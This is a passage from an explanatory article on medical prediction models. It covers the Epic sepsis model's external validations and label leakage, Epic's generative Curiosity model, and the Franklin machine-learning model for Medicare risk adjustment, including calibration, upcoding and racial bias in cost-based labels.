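| SOFA | 0–4 points each for lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys | A rise of 2 points, with suspected infection |
| qSOFA | At least 22 breaths a minute; systolic blood pressure of 100 or less; confusion | Two or more |
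| NEWS2 | Points for breathing, oxygen level, extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature | 5 points for an urgent review |

Suppose a patient has a temperature of 38.5°C, a pulse of 105, 22 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 105 and a raised white cell count, but is alert and has a normal oxygen level without extra oxygen. This patient meets all four SIRS criteria and scores 5 on NEWS2, but meets only one of the three qSOFA criteria. Anyone can see why the tools disagree, because their criteria are published. The tools are also crude. SIRS, for example, counts a pulse of 91 the same as one of 140. None of them gives a probability, so they can't be checked for calibration.

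Epic's first model was a penalised logistic regression. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich, 2021) reports that the company developed it on 405,000 patient encounters. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes and raised an alert when the score passed a threshold set by the hospital. Such a regression is no harder to inspect than the older risk formulas. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, but because it was proprietary, outside researchers could not examine it as they could a published formula.

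### The Michigan validation of 2021

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the score on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to a 2026 review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

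| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 33% of the sepsis cases and raised alerts for 17% of the patients without sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. In most of the 843 cases it detected, doctors had already given antibiotics in time. Only 183 of these patients had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. The researchers also plotted predicted against observed risk and judged the calibration poor.

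Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It added that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases already missed. It could not have improved the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account.

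Michigan's result is in line with the 2026 meta-analysis, which pools the external tests of the model and finds an AUROC of 0.65. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, the hospitals that probably had the most to gain from an early warning.

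### Labels from billing codes

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how Epic labeled sepsis cases. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, was imprecise. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened.

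Under that definition, a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised has no code and is counted as not having sepsis. The evaluation therefore treats an alert for this patient as a false alarm and the absence of one as correct. Hospitals buy early warning systems to find patients their doctors would otherwise miss, but the model learns to predict which patients doctors will diagnose, at about the time they diagnose them.

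Results for the same model under different labels fit this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cull and colleagues that used diagnosis codes to label sepsis cases and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Its patients were different from those behind the 0.63 result, so the label may not explain the whole gap.

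### Predictors that reflect a doctor's suspicion

The first model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics and a blood culture often suspects sepsis already, so a score that rises after the order reflects that suspicion.

A sepsis model can appear accurate by detecting treatment that doctors have already started. In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics for 80 of these 100 patients before the patients meet the formal criteria, and for 90 of the 900 patients without sepsis. A model that uses only the antibiotic order predicts a 47% risk for patients with an order and 2.4% for those without. These predictions match the observed rates, so the model is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.85. Before the orders, however, every patient has the same prediction and the AUROC is 0.5. Calibration and AUROC measured after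 the orders would not reveal that the model gives doctors no new information.

The remedy is to discard every prediction made after doctors have begun to act. Kamran and colleagues did this with Epic's first model at Michigan in 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* and Dutta and colleagues report these results, with the percentages given here as AUROCs:

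| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before treatment for sepsis began | 0.47 |

At 0.47, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the health data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". An honest analyst could have arrived at the impressive figure of 0.87 by not checking when each prediction was made.

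Epic answered that other organisations had found benefits for patients from using the same model. Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. But Dutta and colleagues point out that the study compared two periods and identified sepsis from billing codes. A hospital might record 100 sepsis patients a year, of whom 20 die. If the alerts lead doctors to diagnose 60 milder cases as well, of whom 2 die, recorded mortality falls from 20% to 14% even if nobody's outcome has changed.

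A study at MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, is better evidence because it assigned patients at random. Patients received antibiotics sooner when emergency doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* presented the study, soon after the Michigan validation, as a sign that the alerts worked. A model that discriminates poorly can evidently still speed up treatment in a well-organised department, but earlier antibiotics are only an indirect sign that fewer patients will die.

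### What Epic changed in the second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company also replaced its own definition of sepsis with the international consensus definition.

The second version is a machine-learning model, an ensemble of boosted decision trees. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model uses 66 features, which Epic selected from 900 candidates. It still produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A hospital can use the general version or train the model on its own patients. Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, trained its copy on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023.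 Epic fixed the model's structure and list of inputs, and the health system's staff matched each input to their own records.

Local training adapts the model's weights to local patients, but each hospital then runs a somewhat different model, so a good result in Cleveland doesn't guarantee one in Boston. If the model fails, the cause could be Epic's design, the way the hospital matched its data to the model's inputs, or the threshold the hospital chose.

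The new label improves on billing codes but still depends on doctors' actions. Under Sepsis-3, suspected infection means a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so the label misses patients whose sepsis goes untreated. The model's inputs also still include procedures and drugs given, so only testing could show whether Epic had removed the influence of doctors' suspicions.

Many hospitals were slow to switch to the second version. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

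### Validations of the second version

In 2025 Currey and Tarabichi tested the new model on about 35,000 visits to MetroHealth's emergency department and found an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the first version. Three larger or more varied tests followed in 2026. One, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered four health systems, including Michigan and MetroHealth.

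| | Four health systems | Mass General Brigham | Tufts Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
| Encounters | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Trained on local data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff saw the alerts | Yes | No | No |
| AUROC per hospital stay | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis, when the model detected about 60% of cases | 13–26% | 20% | 14.5% |

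Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions of the model on the same patients. The first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better at all four health systems and at every threshold. At the threshold that detected 60% of cases, the share of correct alerts roughly doubled, from 7–14% to 13–26%.

The improvement mostly held in the test that the first version had failed. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues concluded that accuracy did not decline significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, however, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 before the first lactate order, although it held steady before orders for cultures and antibiotics. A measure of precision also rose in the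 lactate comparison, which suggests that it covered sicker patients, so doctors' suspicions may not explain the whole fall.

Staff at the four health systems saw the alerts, which may have inflated the measured accuracy. A false alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. If the patient's organ function is also poor, the patient then meets the Sepsis-3 criteria and the alert counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in the rate of sepsis after the switch, so a large effect is unlikely. The silent tests at Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoided this problem because staff did not see the alerts.

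The headline sensitivity also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, when Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores if no blood count is available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory, in Georgia, and 30% at Michigan. Detecting 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan means detecting about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

#### Calibration and thresholds

The second version's score is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The threshold that detected 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a score of 25 would raise an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

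Dutta and colleagues nevertheless rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with outcomes. The average gap was 5 percentage points under Sepsis-3, which is large when only 2.9% of patients had sepsis, and they call the calibration relatively poor. Even at very high scores, no more than half of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

The definition of sepsis also changed the results, so a vendor or a critic could pick the definition that suits their argument. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses for hospital quality reports and 0.85 under the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for surveillance. There were 2,366 sepsis cases under the Medicare definition, 3,881 under the CDC definition and 5,832 under Sepsis-3.

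#### How many alerts a nurse would see

An AUROC calculated per hospital stay usually uses only a patient's highest score, but a nurse has to decide whether each alert matters when it appears. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also tested, for each hour of the stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, a common way to spare staff repeated interruptions, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alerts muted later correct ones.

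Locally trained versions did much better on comparable measures. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours. Local training probably explains some of the difference, but differences in method may also contribute. Tuttle and colleagues left out the first two hours and compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the model's measured performance did not benefit from sepsis and high scores both being more common soon after arrival. They also used qSOFA where Sepsis-3 normally uses the full SOFA score.

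Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that, even with local training, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. At Tufts the model also did worst for patients over 69, who had the most sepsis. Its AUROC for this group was 0.75, and about a third of those without sepsis would have triggered an alert.

The timing of the useful alerts is also uncertain. In the four health systems, the median warning time before the onset of sepsis ranged from about 2 to 10 hours. But *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. By that standard, many of the warnings would come too late. The 7 hours may be an overestimate, because people who read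 a written case in a survey about sepsis are perhaps quicker to suspect it than a doctor on a busy ward.

### The missing comparison with older criteria

None of the three 2026 validations compared the second version with SIRS, SOFA, qSOFA or an early warning score on the same patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that the second version outperforms SIRS, SOFA and qSOFA, but they rely on an earlier study of other patients. The only older score they tested alongside it was Epic's first version. Outperforming that score is a modest achievement because the first version performed poorly before treatment.

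A fair comparison of the Epic model with SOFA or SIRS would be difficult because both are part of the definitions used to label sepsis cases. A rise of 2 points in SOFA is half of the Sepsis-3 definition, and Medicare's definition requires two SIRS criteria, so each tool would be tested partly against itself. NEWS2 would be a better comparison, since hospitals already collect its measurements and neither definition is built on it. Without that test, a hospital can't know how much it gains from using the Epic model's 66 features instead of NEWS2's seven.

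Epic now advises each hospital to validate the model locally. In response to criticism of the company's tools in the 2026 meta-analysis, a spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology journalist, that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and that the finding in favour of local validation matched Epic's own guidance. The advice is sound, but it leaves much of the work of finding errors to the hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without validating them.

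### One model for many predictions

Epic is also developing models that could replace dozens of separate scores. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, formerly called Comet and now Curiosity. The work follows smaller research models such as Foresight and ETHOS. The training data come from Cosmos, which holds records without names for more than 300 million patients, contributed by health systems that use Epic's software.

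The software turns each record into a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, test results, drug orders and the passage of time. The model learns to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. To estimate the risk of an outcome, the model generates many possible continuations of a patient's record, and the software counts how many contain that outcome. If 6 of 60 continuations include a death within 30 days, the estimated risk is 10%. The software can use the same continuations to estimate the risk of a heart attack or another hospital stay.

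Waxler and colleagues tested 78 tasks and found that the largest model generally matched or beat models trained for a single task, though not for complications in patients with high cholesterol. The newest version has 4.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94 for predicting recorded deaths and 0.80 for readmission within 30 days, compared with 0.72 for a model trained only to predict readmission. They did not test sepsis, so there is no evidence yet that the model could replace the sepsis score.

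Published evidence on calibration is limited. Waxler and colleagues showed good agreement between predicted and observed numbers of office, emergency and hospital visits, but did not check calibration within subgroups of patients. Nagarathnam and colleagues added calibration curves for death, but state that their results do not establish that the estimates are calibrated risks for individuals. They call for testing in local settings and relevant subgroups before routine use. Most of the researchers on both papers work for Epic.

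Estimating risk by counting simulations creates calibration problems of its own. With 60 continuations per patient, even a perfect model would mostly give estimates between about 2% and 18% for patients whose true risk is 10%. About three quarters of patients with a true risk of 0.5% would get an estimate of zero. The software also discards continuations that run out of space before the end of the period, unless they already contain a death. Continuations run out of space more often when a record is dense with events. If 6 of 60 end in death and 10 of the others are discarded, the estimate rises from 10% to 12% (6 out of 50).

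The outcome label is also incomplete, because hospitals don't always learn of deaths at home. If the records miss one death in five, a model that predicts 8% for patients with a true risk of 10% will look perfectly calibrated.

These models could also rely on doctors' suspicions, as the first sepsis model did. Curiosity receives a marker when staff collect a sample for a laboratory test, before the result exists, so its predictions can reflect someone's decision to order the test. Waxler and colleagues found that their model often flagged patients weeks before a diagnosis, but acknowledged that they did not check whether doctors were already investigating the disease. The analysis that Kamran and colleagues applied to the sepsis model would show whether they were.

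A hospital's ability to inspect Epic's models depends on its relationship with the company. Epic's customers can see full details of how it developed the second sepsis model. Since February 2026, researchers at organisations that take part in Cosmos have also had access to Curiosity models, so they can compare predictions with their own patients' outcomes. For one patient with a 10% risk of death, they can read the six simulated histories that end in death. Each history describes a possible course of illness but does not show which entries in the patient's real record made it likely.

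## Franklin: a machine-learning model tested against Medicare's payment formula

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and three other American universities have built Franklin, a machine-learning model that could replace the HCC formula in setting Medicare's payments to private insurers. In *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026) gave both models a person's age, sex and diagnosis codes from the previous year. They report that Franklin fits costs three times as well as the HCC formula, a result that holds for the logarithm of cost. For cost in dollars, which is what Medicare pays, the same statistic improves by about a tenth.

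### From diagnosis codes to a predicted cost

Franklin groups diagnosis codes by algorithm, whereas the HCC formula uses categories made by experts. One algorithm turns each code into an embedding, a list of 50 numbers, based only on which codes occur together in patients' claims. Codes for related illnesses therefore end up with similar embeddings. A second algorithm divides the codes into 250 clusters. The clusters have no names, but most of them make sense to a reader. For example, one contains five codes for obesity, and another contains twelve for abdominal pain.

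The software then gives each patient a value for every cluster, equal to the highest similarity between any of the patient's codes and the cluster's centre. Suppose a patient has one code for obesity and one for a sprained wrist, with similarities of 0.95 and 0.10 to the centre of the obesity cluster. The patient's value for that cluster is 0.95. A second obesity code with a similarity of 0.90 would not change it, much as the HCC formula counts two heart failure codes only once. But the second code could still raise the patient's values for the other 249 clusters, because every code has some similarity to each of them.

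The 250 values, along with age and sex, go into XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence. Each tree divides patients by simple rules, such as whether they are over 80 and have a high value for a certain cluster, and predicts the error left by the earlier trees. The model predicts the logarithm of next year's cost. Because the trees combine many facts, the same diagnosis can raise one patient's predicted cost and lower another's.

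CMS's hypothetical 74-year-old man has unstable angina and minor complaints that added nothing to his HCC score, but Franklin would include their codes along with his other diagnosis codes. He would need a separate version of the model because he has Medicaid. Shenfeld and colleagues built Franklin for Medicare's largest payment group, people aged 65 and over who live at home and have neither Medicaid nor end-stage kidney disease.

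Shenfeld and colleagues took a random 20% sample of this group from traditional Medicare, 4,176,666 people, and used diagnoses from 2018 to predict costs in 2019. They used a fifth of the sample to learn the embeddings, two fifths to form the clusters and train the trees, and a fifth to tune the model. They used the last fifth, about 850,000 people, only for the comparison with the HCC formula. The main analysis leaves out people who died, whose last months are often expensive. They report that including these people gave consistent results.

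### Accuracy in logs and in dollars

| Measure | Franklin | HCC formula |
|---|---|---|
| R² of log cost | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| R² of cost in dollars | 0.121 | 0.110 |
| Average error, ignoring its direction | $7,223 | $7,409 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual rank | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Share of the cheapest fifth of people identified | 60% | 35% |
| Share of the costliest fifth of people identified | 47% | 44% |
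| People ranked at least 40 percentiles too high | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| People ranked at least 40 percentiles too low | 7.1% | 10.9% |

R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Ezekiel Emanuel, one of Franklin's developers, told Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that "Franklin is three times more accurate than HCC". The institute's article supports this with the figures 0.44 and 0.15 but omits that they are for the logarithm of cost. When cost is measured in dollars, Franklin's R² is 1.1 percentage points higher than HCC's and its average error is 2.5% lower.

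The two scales differ so much because logarithms measure ratios. If a model predicts $400 for a person who costs $200, and $40,000 for a person who costs $20,000, both predictions are twice the actual cost, so the errors are equal on the log scale. In dollars, the second error is 100 times as large, and after squaring it counts 10,000 times as much. The step from $1 to $400 is also as large on the log scale as the step from $400 to $160,000. A fifth of the people in the sample cost less than $414 in the year, so a model that sorts this group well can greatly increase its R² for log cost while reducing its dollar errors very little.

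Franklin's advantage is mainly among lower-cost patients. About 47% of the sample had no diagnosis in any of the 115 paying categories, so the HCC formula could use only their age and sex. Its predictions for them had a rank correlation of 0.08 with their actual costs, compared with 0.59 for Franklin. The gap was much narrower among people with two or more paying categories, at 0.30 for the formula and 0.45 for Franklin.

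Measuring error in log cost also favours Franklin, because its developers trained it on log cost, whereas CMS fitted the HCC weights to dollars. Shenfeld and colleagues recalibrated the HCC scores to log cost before comparing them, however. Franklin still does slightly better in dollars, the scale on which the formula should do best, and this is a real but small achievement.

*Incorporating machine learning and social determinants of health indicators*, a 2020 study of privately insured adults, found a larger gain in predicting dollar spending, with boosted trees raising R² from 0.327 to 0.388. However, *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) reports that a plain regression on HCC categories explained 12.7% of spending in a sample much like Franklin's, slightly more than Franklin's 12.1%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because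 the 2025 sample included people who died and the regression accounted for county, but an advantage of one percentage point is evidently no larger than the effect of such details.

### The developers' case for the log scale

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that R² in dollars is a poor measure of a model's predictions because a few extremely expensive patients dominate it. Much of those patients' cost comes from hospital admissions, which nobody can predict well from diagnosis codes, so a model could improve its predictions for almost everyone else without raising its R² much.

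Their second argument is about chance. Even when a formula pays correctly on average, a particular insurer's predictive ratio will differ somewhat from 1, and small insurers face the largest swings. Assuming that the logarithms of costs follow a bell curve, Shenfeld and colleagues split the variance of this ratio into a factor that no model can change and a factor that depends on the model:

exp((1 − R²) × σ²) − 1

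Here R² is measured on log cost, and σ² is the variance of log cost. If σ² is 2.5, a plausible value for Medicare, the factor is 7.4 for the HCC formula and 3.1 for Franklin. On this reasoning, a higher R² for log cost would protect insurers, especially small ones, from bad luck.

A simpler calculation casts doubt on this. An insurer's gain or loss is the sum of the prediction errors for its members, in dollars. If people join at random, the variance of that sum is proportional to the share of dollar variation that the model leaves unexplained, which is 0.890 for the HCC formula and 0.879 for Franklin, a difference of only about 1%. Yearly spending in Reitsma and colleagues' sample had a standard deviation of $18,581, so an insurer with 20,000 members would typically gain or lose about $124 per member under the HCC formula and $123 under Franklin.

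The case for Franklin is stronger when people do not join plans at random. Under the HCC formula, an insurer receives the same payment for any two 70-year-old women who have no diagnoses in a paying category. If one has no diagnoses and the other has a long list of minor ones, the insurer can guess who will cost less and design its plans and marketing to attract her. Franklin would predict different costs for the two women, so the insurer would gain less by choosing between them. These differences are small for each person, but they are predictable and apply to nearly half of the members.

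To estimate what this might save, Shenfeld and colleagues simulated insurers that tend to attract people who cost less than predicted. When this tendency was weakest, Franklin reduced the overpayment from $110 to $87 per member per year, and when it was strongest, from $510 to $427. From these results, they extrapolated yearly savings of $750 million to $3.25 billion. The upper figure appears to come from an arithmetic error, since the article gives the difference between $510 and $427 as $99 instead of $83. The corrected saving would be about $2.7 billion.

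Even the larger sum is only about 4% of the projected excess spending from selection and coding together. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, puts that spending at $76 billion a year. The simulated insurers also respond to people's actual future costs, which real insurers can only estimate. Shenfeld and colleagues call the simulations "at best suggestive".

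### Converting a log prediction into a payment

Predictions of the logarithm of cost must be converted to dollars before CMS can use them to pay insurers, and simply reversing the logarithm gives payments that are too low. Suppose two people have similar diagnoses, but one costs $100 and the other $10,000. The base-10 logarithms of their costs are 2 and 4. The average of these is 3, which converts back to $1,000, but the average cost is $5,050. An insurer that received $1,000 for each person would have $2,000 to cover $10,100 of care.

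Multiplying the prediction by 5.05 would correct the payment for this pair, but other people need a different correction. Suppose another two people cost $900 and $1,100. The average of the logarithms of their costs converts back to $995, almost the same as for the first pair. Their true average is $1,000, so their prediction needs hardly any correction. A log-cost model would give all four people nearly the same prediction. Multiplying every prediction by 3.03 would make the total payment correct, and the insurer would receive about $3,000 for each person. That is 40% too little for the first pair and about three times the average cost of the second.

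The first pair might have a disease that rarely leads to a hospital stay but is very expensive when it does, while the second pair might have a condition that needs regular check-ups. A correction that uses only the predicted value cannot distinguish the two conditions. The model has to learn the average cost in dollars, or its owner has to check the payments for each condition separately.

Shenfeld and colleagues converted Franklin's predictions to dollars, calibrated them, and then divided people into ten equal groups, or deciles, by predicted cost. They took the HCC formula's predictive ratios from CMS's published figures. The last two columns give the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of actual costs.

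| Decile of predicted cost | Predictive ratio, Franklin | Predictive ratio, HCC | Spread, Franklin | Spread, HCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.990 | 0.977 | $437 | $1,881 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.981 | $1,180 | $2,153 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 1.026 | $1,609 | $2,139 |
| 4 | 0.987 | 1.003 | $1,996 | $2,587 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.995 | $2,461 | $2,927 |
| 6 | 1.020 | 0.993 | $3,073 | $3,514 |
| 7 | 0.988 | 0.996 | $3,989 | $4,442 |
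| 8 | 0.975 | 0.996 | $5,592 | $6,526 |
| 9 | 0.995 | 1.006 | $9,122 | $10,682 |
| 10 (highest) | 0.999 | 1.003 | $21,721 | $22,131 |

Both models' ratios are well within the range of 0.90 to 1.10 that CMS treats as accurate. As Shenfeld and colleagues point out, an analyst can calibrate any risk model to give ratios near 1, so these figures show only that the conversion to dollars worked for each decile as a whole. A decile could still combine underpaid heart failure patients with overpaid patients who have milder conditions. A predictive ratio for each disease would reveal such an error, but the article's results for particular diseases are rank correlations and R² of log cost, which would not.

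The spread in costs is narrower under Franklin in the nine lower deciles, which gives insurers less opportunity to select low-cost patients at a given payment. Part of the difference in the first decile arises because Franklin assigns lower-cost people to it, and their costs cannot vary much. In the highest decile, which involves the most money, the spread does not differ significantly between the two models.

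One of the main arguments for replacing the HCC formula is also hard to reconcile with the decile figures. Shenfeld and colleagues write that the formula overpredicts costs by 46%, or nearly $1,200 a person, for people without a paying category, but they cite a 2021 CMS report that predates the current version of the formula. Most of these people probably fall into the four lowest deciles, where the current version's ratios run from 0.98 to 1.03.

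### What an auditor could still check

*Cross-sectional analysis of accuracy versus interpretability in Medicare Advantage risk adjustment*, from 2026, reached a more cautious conclusion about machine learning for Medicare's payments than Franklin's developers did. It compared several kinds of model on the 2018–2019 claims of 3,602,618 beneficiaries. The researchers found that machine learning, especially boosted trees, improved accuracy modestly but made the model more than 1,000 times as complex, measured by the number of coefficients. They judged accuracy by the size of the errors rather than by R² of log cost, and their conclusion agrees with Franklin's results in dollars.

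Counting coefficients is a crude way to measure how well people can understand a model, but losing that understanding would make audits harder. An auditor who finds an unsupported heart failure code can use the HCC formula to look up how much the code adds to the payment. With Franklin, the auditor would have to remove the code and run the model again. The difference would depend on the patient's other codes, and removing two unsupported codes together could change the payment by more or less than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. In some cases, removing a false diagnosis could raise the payment.

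Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that CMS could publish the whole model or offer a service that computes scores. Either would let an outsider reproduce a payment, but would also let an insurer use software to test every diagnosis that a patient's record might support and submit those that increase the payment.

Both studies nevertheless suggest that boosted trees could discourage upcoding, the practice of recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones, to increase payment. In the cross-sectional study, the trees' predictions responded less to additional coding. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that insurers would struggle to find profitable codes under Franklin because each code's effect varies with the others and can be negative. But in 2018 and 2019 no insurer had a reason to adapt its coding to such a model. Negative effects also reward insurers for omitting real diagnoses, an incentive that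 CMS's rule against negative weights prevents. Shenfeld acknowledged to Penn LDI that Franklin is not immune to gaming and that the "arms race" between CMS and insurers is a real concern.

Penn LDI also reports that a test on data from 2022 and 2023 confirmed Franklin's advantage, though it gives no figures. So far the evidence comes from the developers, who are preparing software to help CMS adopt the model. Shenfeld also founded a health technology consultancy.

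### Machine learning within clinicians' hierarchies

*A Novel Machine Learning Algorithm for Creating Risk-Adjusted Payment Formulas* (Andriola, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) describes the Diagnostic Cost Group algorithm, an older design that uses machine learning but keeps the clinicians' hierarchies. Clinicians first sorted about 72,000 diagnosis codes into some 3,000 narrow groups and placed these in 218 disease hierarchies. They also scored each group from 0 to 5 according to how vague it was and how easily an insurer could exploit it. The standard model excludes groups with a score of 4 or 5, which include most symptoms.

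The algorithm then starts with the most expensive diagnoses. In each hierarchy, it finds those that add more than $50,000 to a patient's yearly cost and combines the ones with similar costs. If a patient has one of these, it ignores the cheaper diagnoses in the same hierarchy. It repeats the search at $40,000, then $30,000, and so on. Asthma therefore overrides a cough but not diabetes. The predicted cost is a sum of weights, as in the HCC formula, so an auditor can trace each amount to a diagnosis.

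Andriola and colleagues tested the model on privately insured Americans under 65 and found an R² of 0.535 in dollars, compared with 0.428 for the HCC categories that the government uses for its insurance marketplaces. Both figures are far above Franklin's 0.121 because the task was easier. The model predicted spending in the same year as the diagnoses, so the cost of treating a heart attack was counted in the year it was coded, and the researchers capped each person's spending at $250,000.

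They also removed the clinicians' restrictions one at a time:

| Version | R² in dollars | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.535 | 624 |
| Includes the exploitable diagnoses | 0.539 | 683 |
| Severe diagnoses no longer override mild ones | 0.541 | 687 |
| Allows negative and insignificant weights | 0.534 | 672 |
| Adds a weight for every narrow group | 0.589 | 2,929 |

Each safeguard alone reduced accuracy very little. The last version was noticeably more accurate, but under it insurers would be paid for accumulating codes. Andriola and colleagues did not test the next year's costs or people over 65, so Medicare would need its own comparison before concluding that Franklin must omit such safeguards.

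### Recorded spending as a stand-in for need

Franklin's label is what Medicare spent on a person, which depends on how ill the person was and also on how much care the person received. Shenfeld and colleagues report the share of each racial or ethnic group that fell into the lowest tenth of costs:

| Group | Lowest tenth under HCC | Lowest tenth under Franklin | Lowest tenth of actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
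| Black | 10.1% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Hispanic | 12.2% | 22.9% | 23.1% |
| White | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Franklin's predictions match actual spending almost exactly. But Black and Hispanic patients tend to have lower recorded spending than white patients with similar clinical risk, so a model can predict their costs correctly and still understate their need for care.

The best-known example of this problem is a commercial algorithm that predicted patients' healthcare costs, which hospitals used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients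 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

On average, Black patients in the data had 58% more active illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more, so cost understated the difference in health. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Testing calibration against cost would not have revealed the problem, because the error was using cost to represent health.

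The consequences are less direct in Medicare Advantage, where a low prediction reduces the insurer's revenue but does not by itself deny anyone a service. The current formula pays more than recorded spending for several minority groups. Reitsma and colleagues fitted a regression similar to Medicare's to data on 4.4 million people. Its predictions exceeded recorded spending by $691 a year for Black beneficiaries, $1,088 for Hispanic beneficiaries and $1,513 for Asian and Pacific Islander beneficiaries, and fell short by $448 for American Indians and Alaska Natives and $129 for white beneficiaries.

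Franklin would probably remove much of the excess payment for Black and Hispanic members. That is a correction if payments should match what members will actually cost, but if they should cover the care members would receive with equal access, it takes money away from insurers that enrol people who already receive too little care. Measuring the model's accuracy cannot show which aim is right. The present excess is also a poor remedy for unequal care, since insurers don't have to spend it on those members.

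### Setting a target for each group

Another approach is to set a target payment for each group and make the formula meet it. In *Fair regression for health care spending*, Zink and Rose (2020) developed such methods for groups that existing formulas underpaid. Reitsma and colleagues applied the idea to race and ethnicity in Medicare. They estimated what members of minority groups would cost if they used care the way white beneficiaries of similar age, health and county did. To reach that level, payments would have to rise by a further $518 a year for Black beneficiaries, $513 for Hispanic, $604 for Asian and Pacific Islander, and $300 for American Indian and Alaska Native beneficiaries.

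One way to meet the targets is constrained regression, which chooses the weights that

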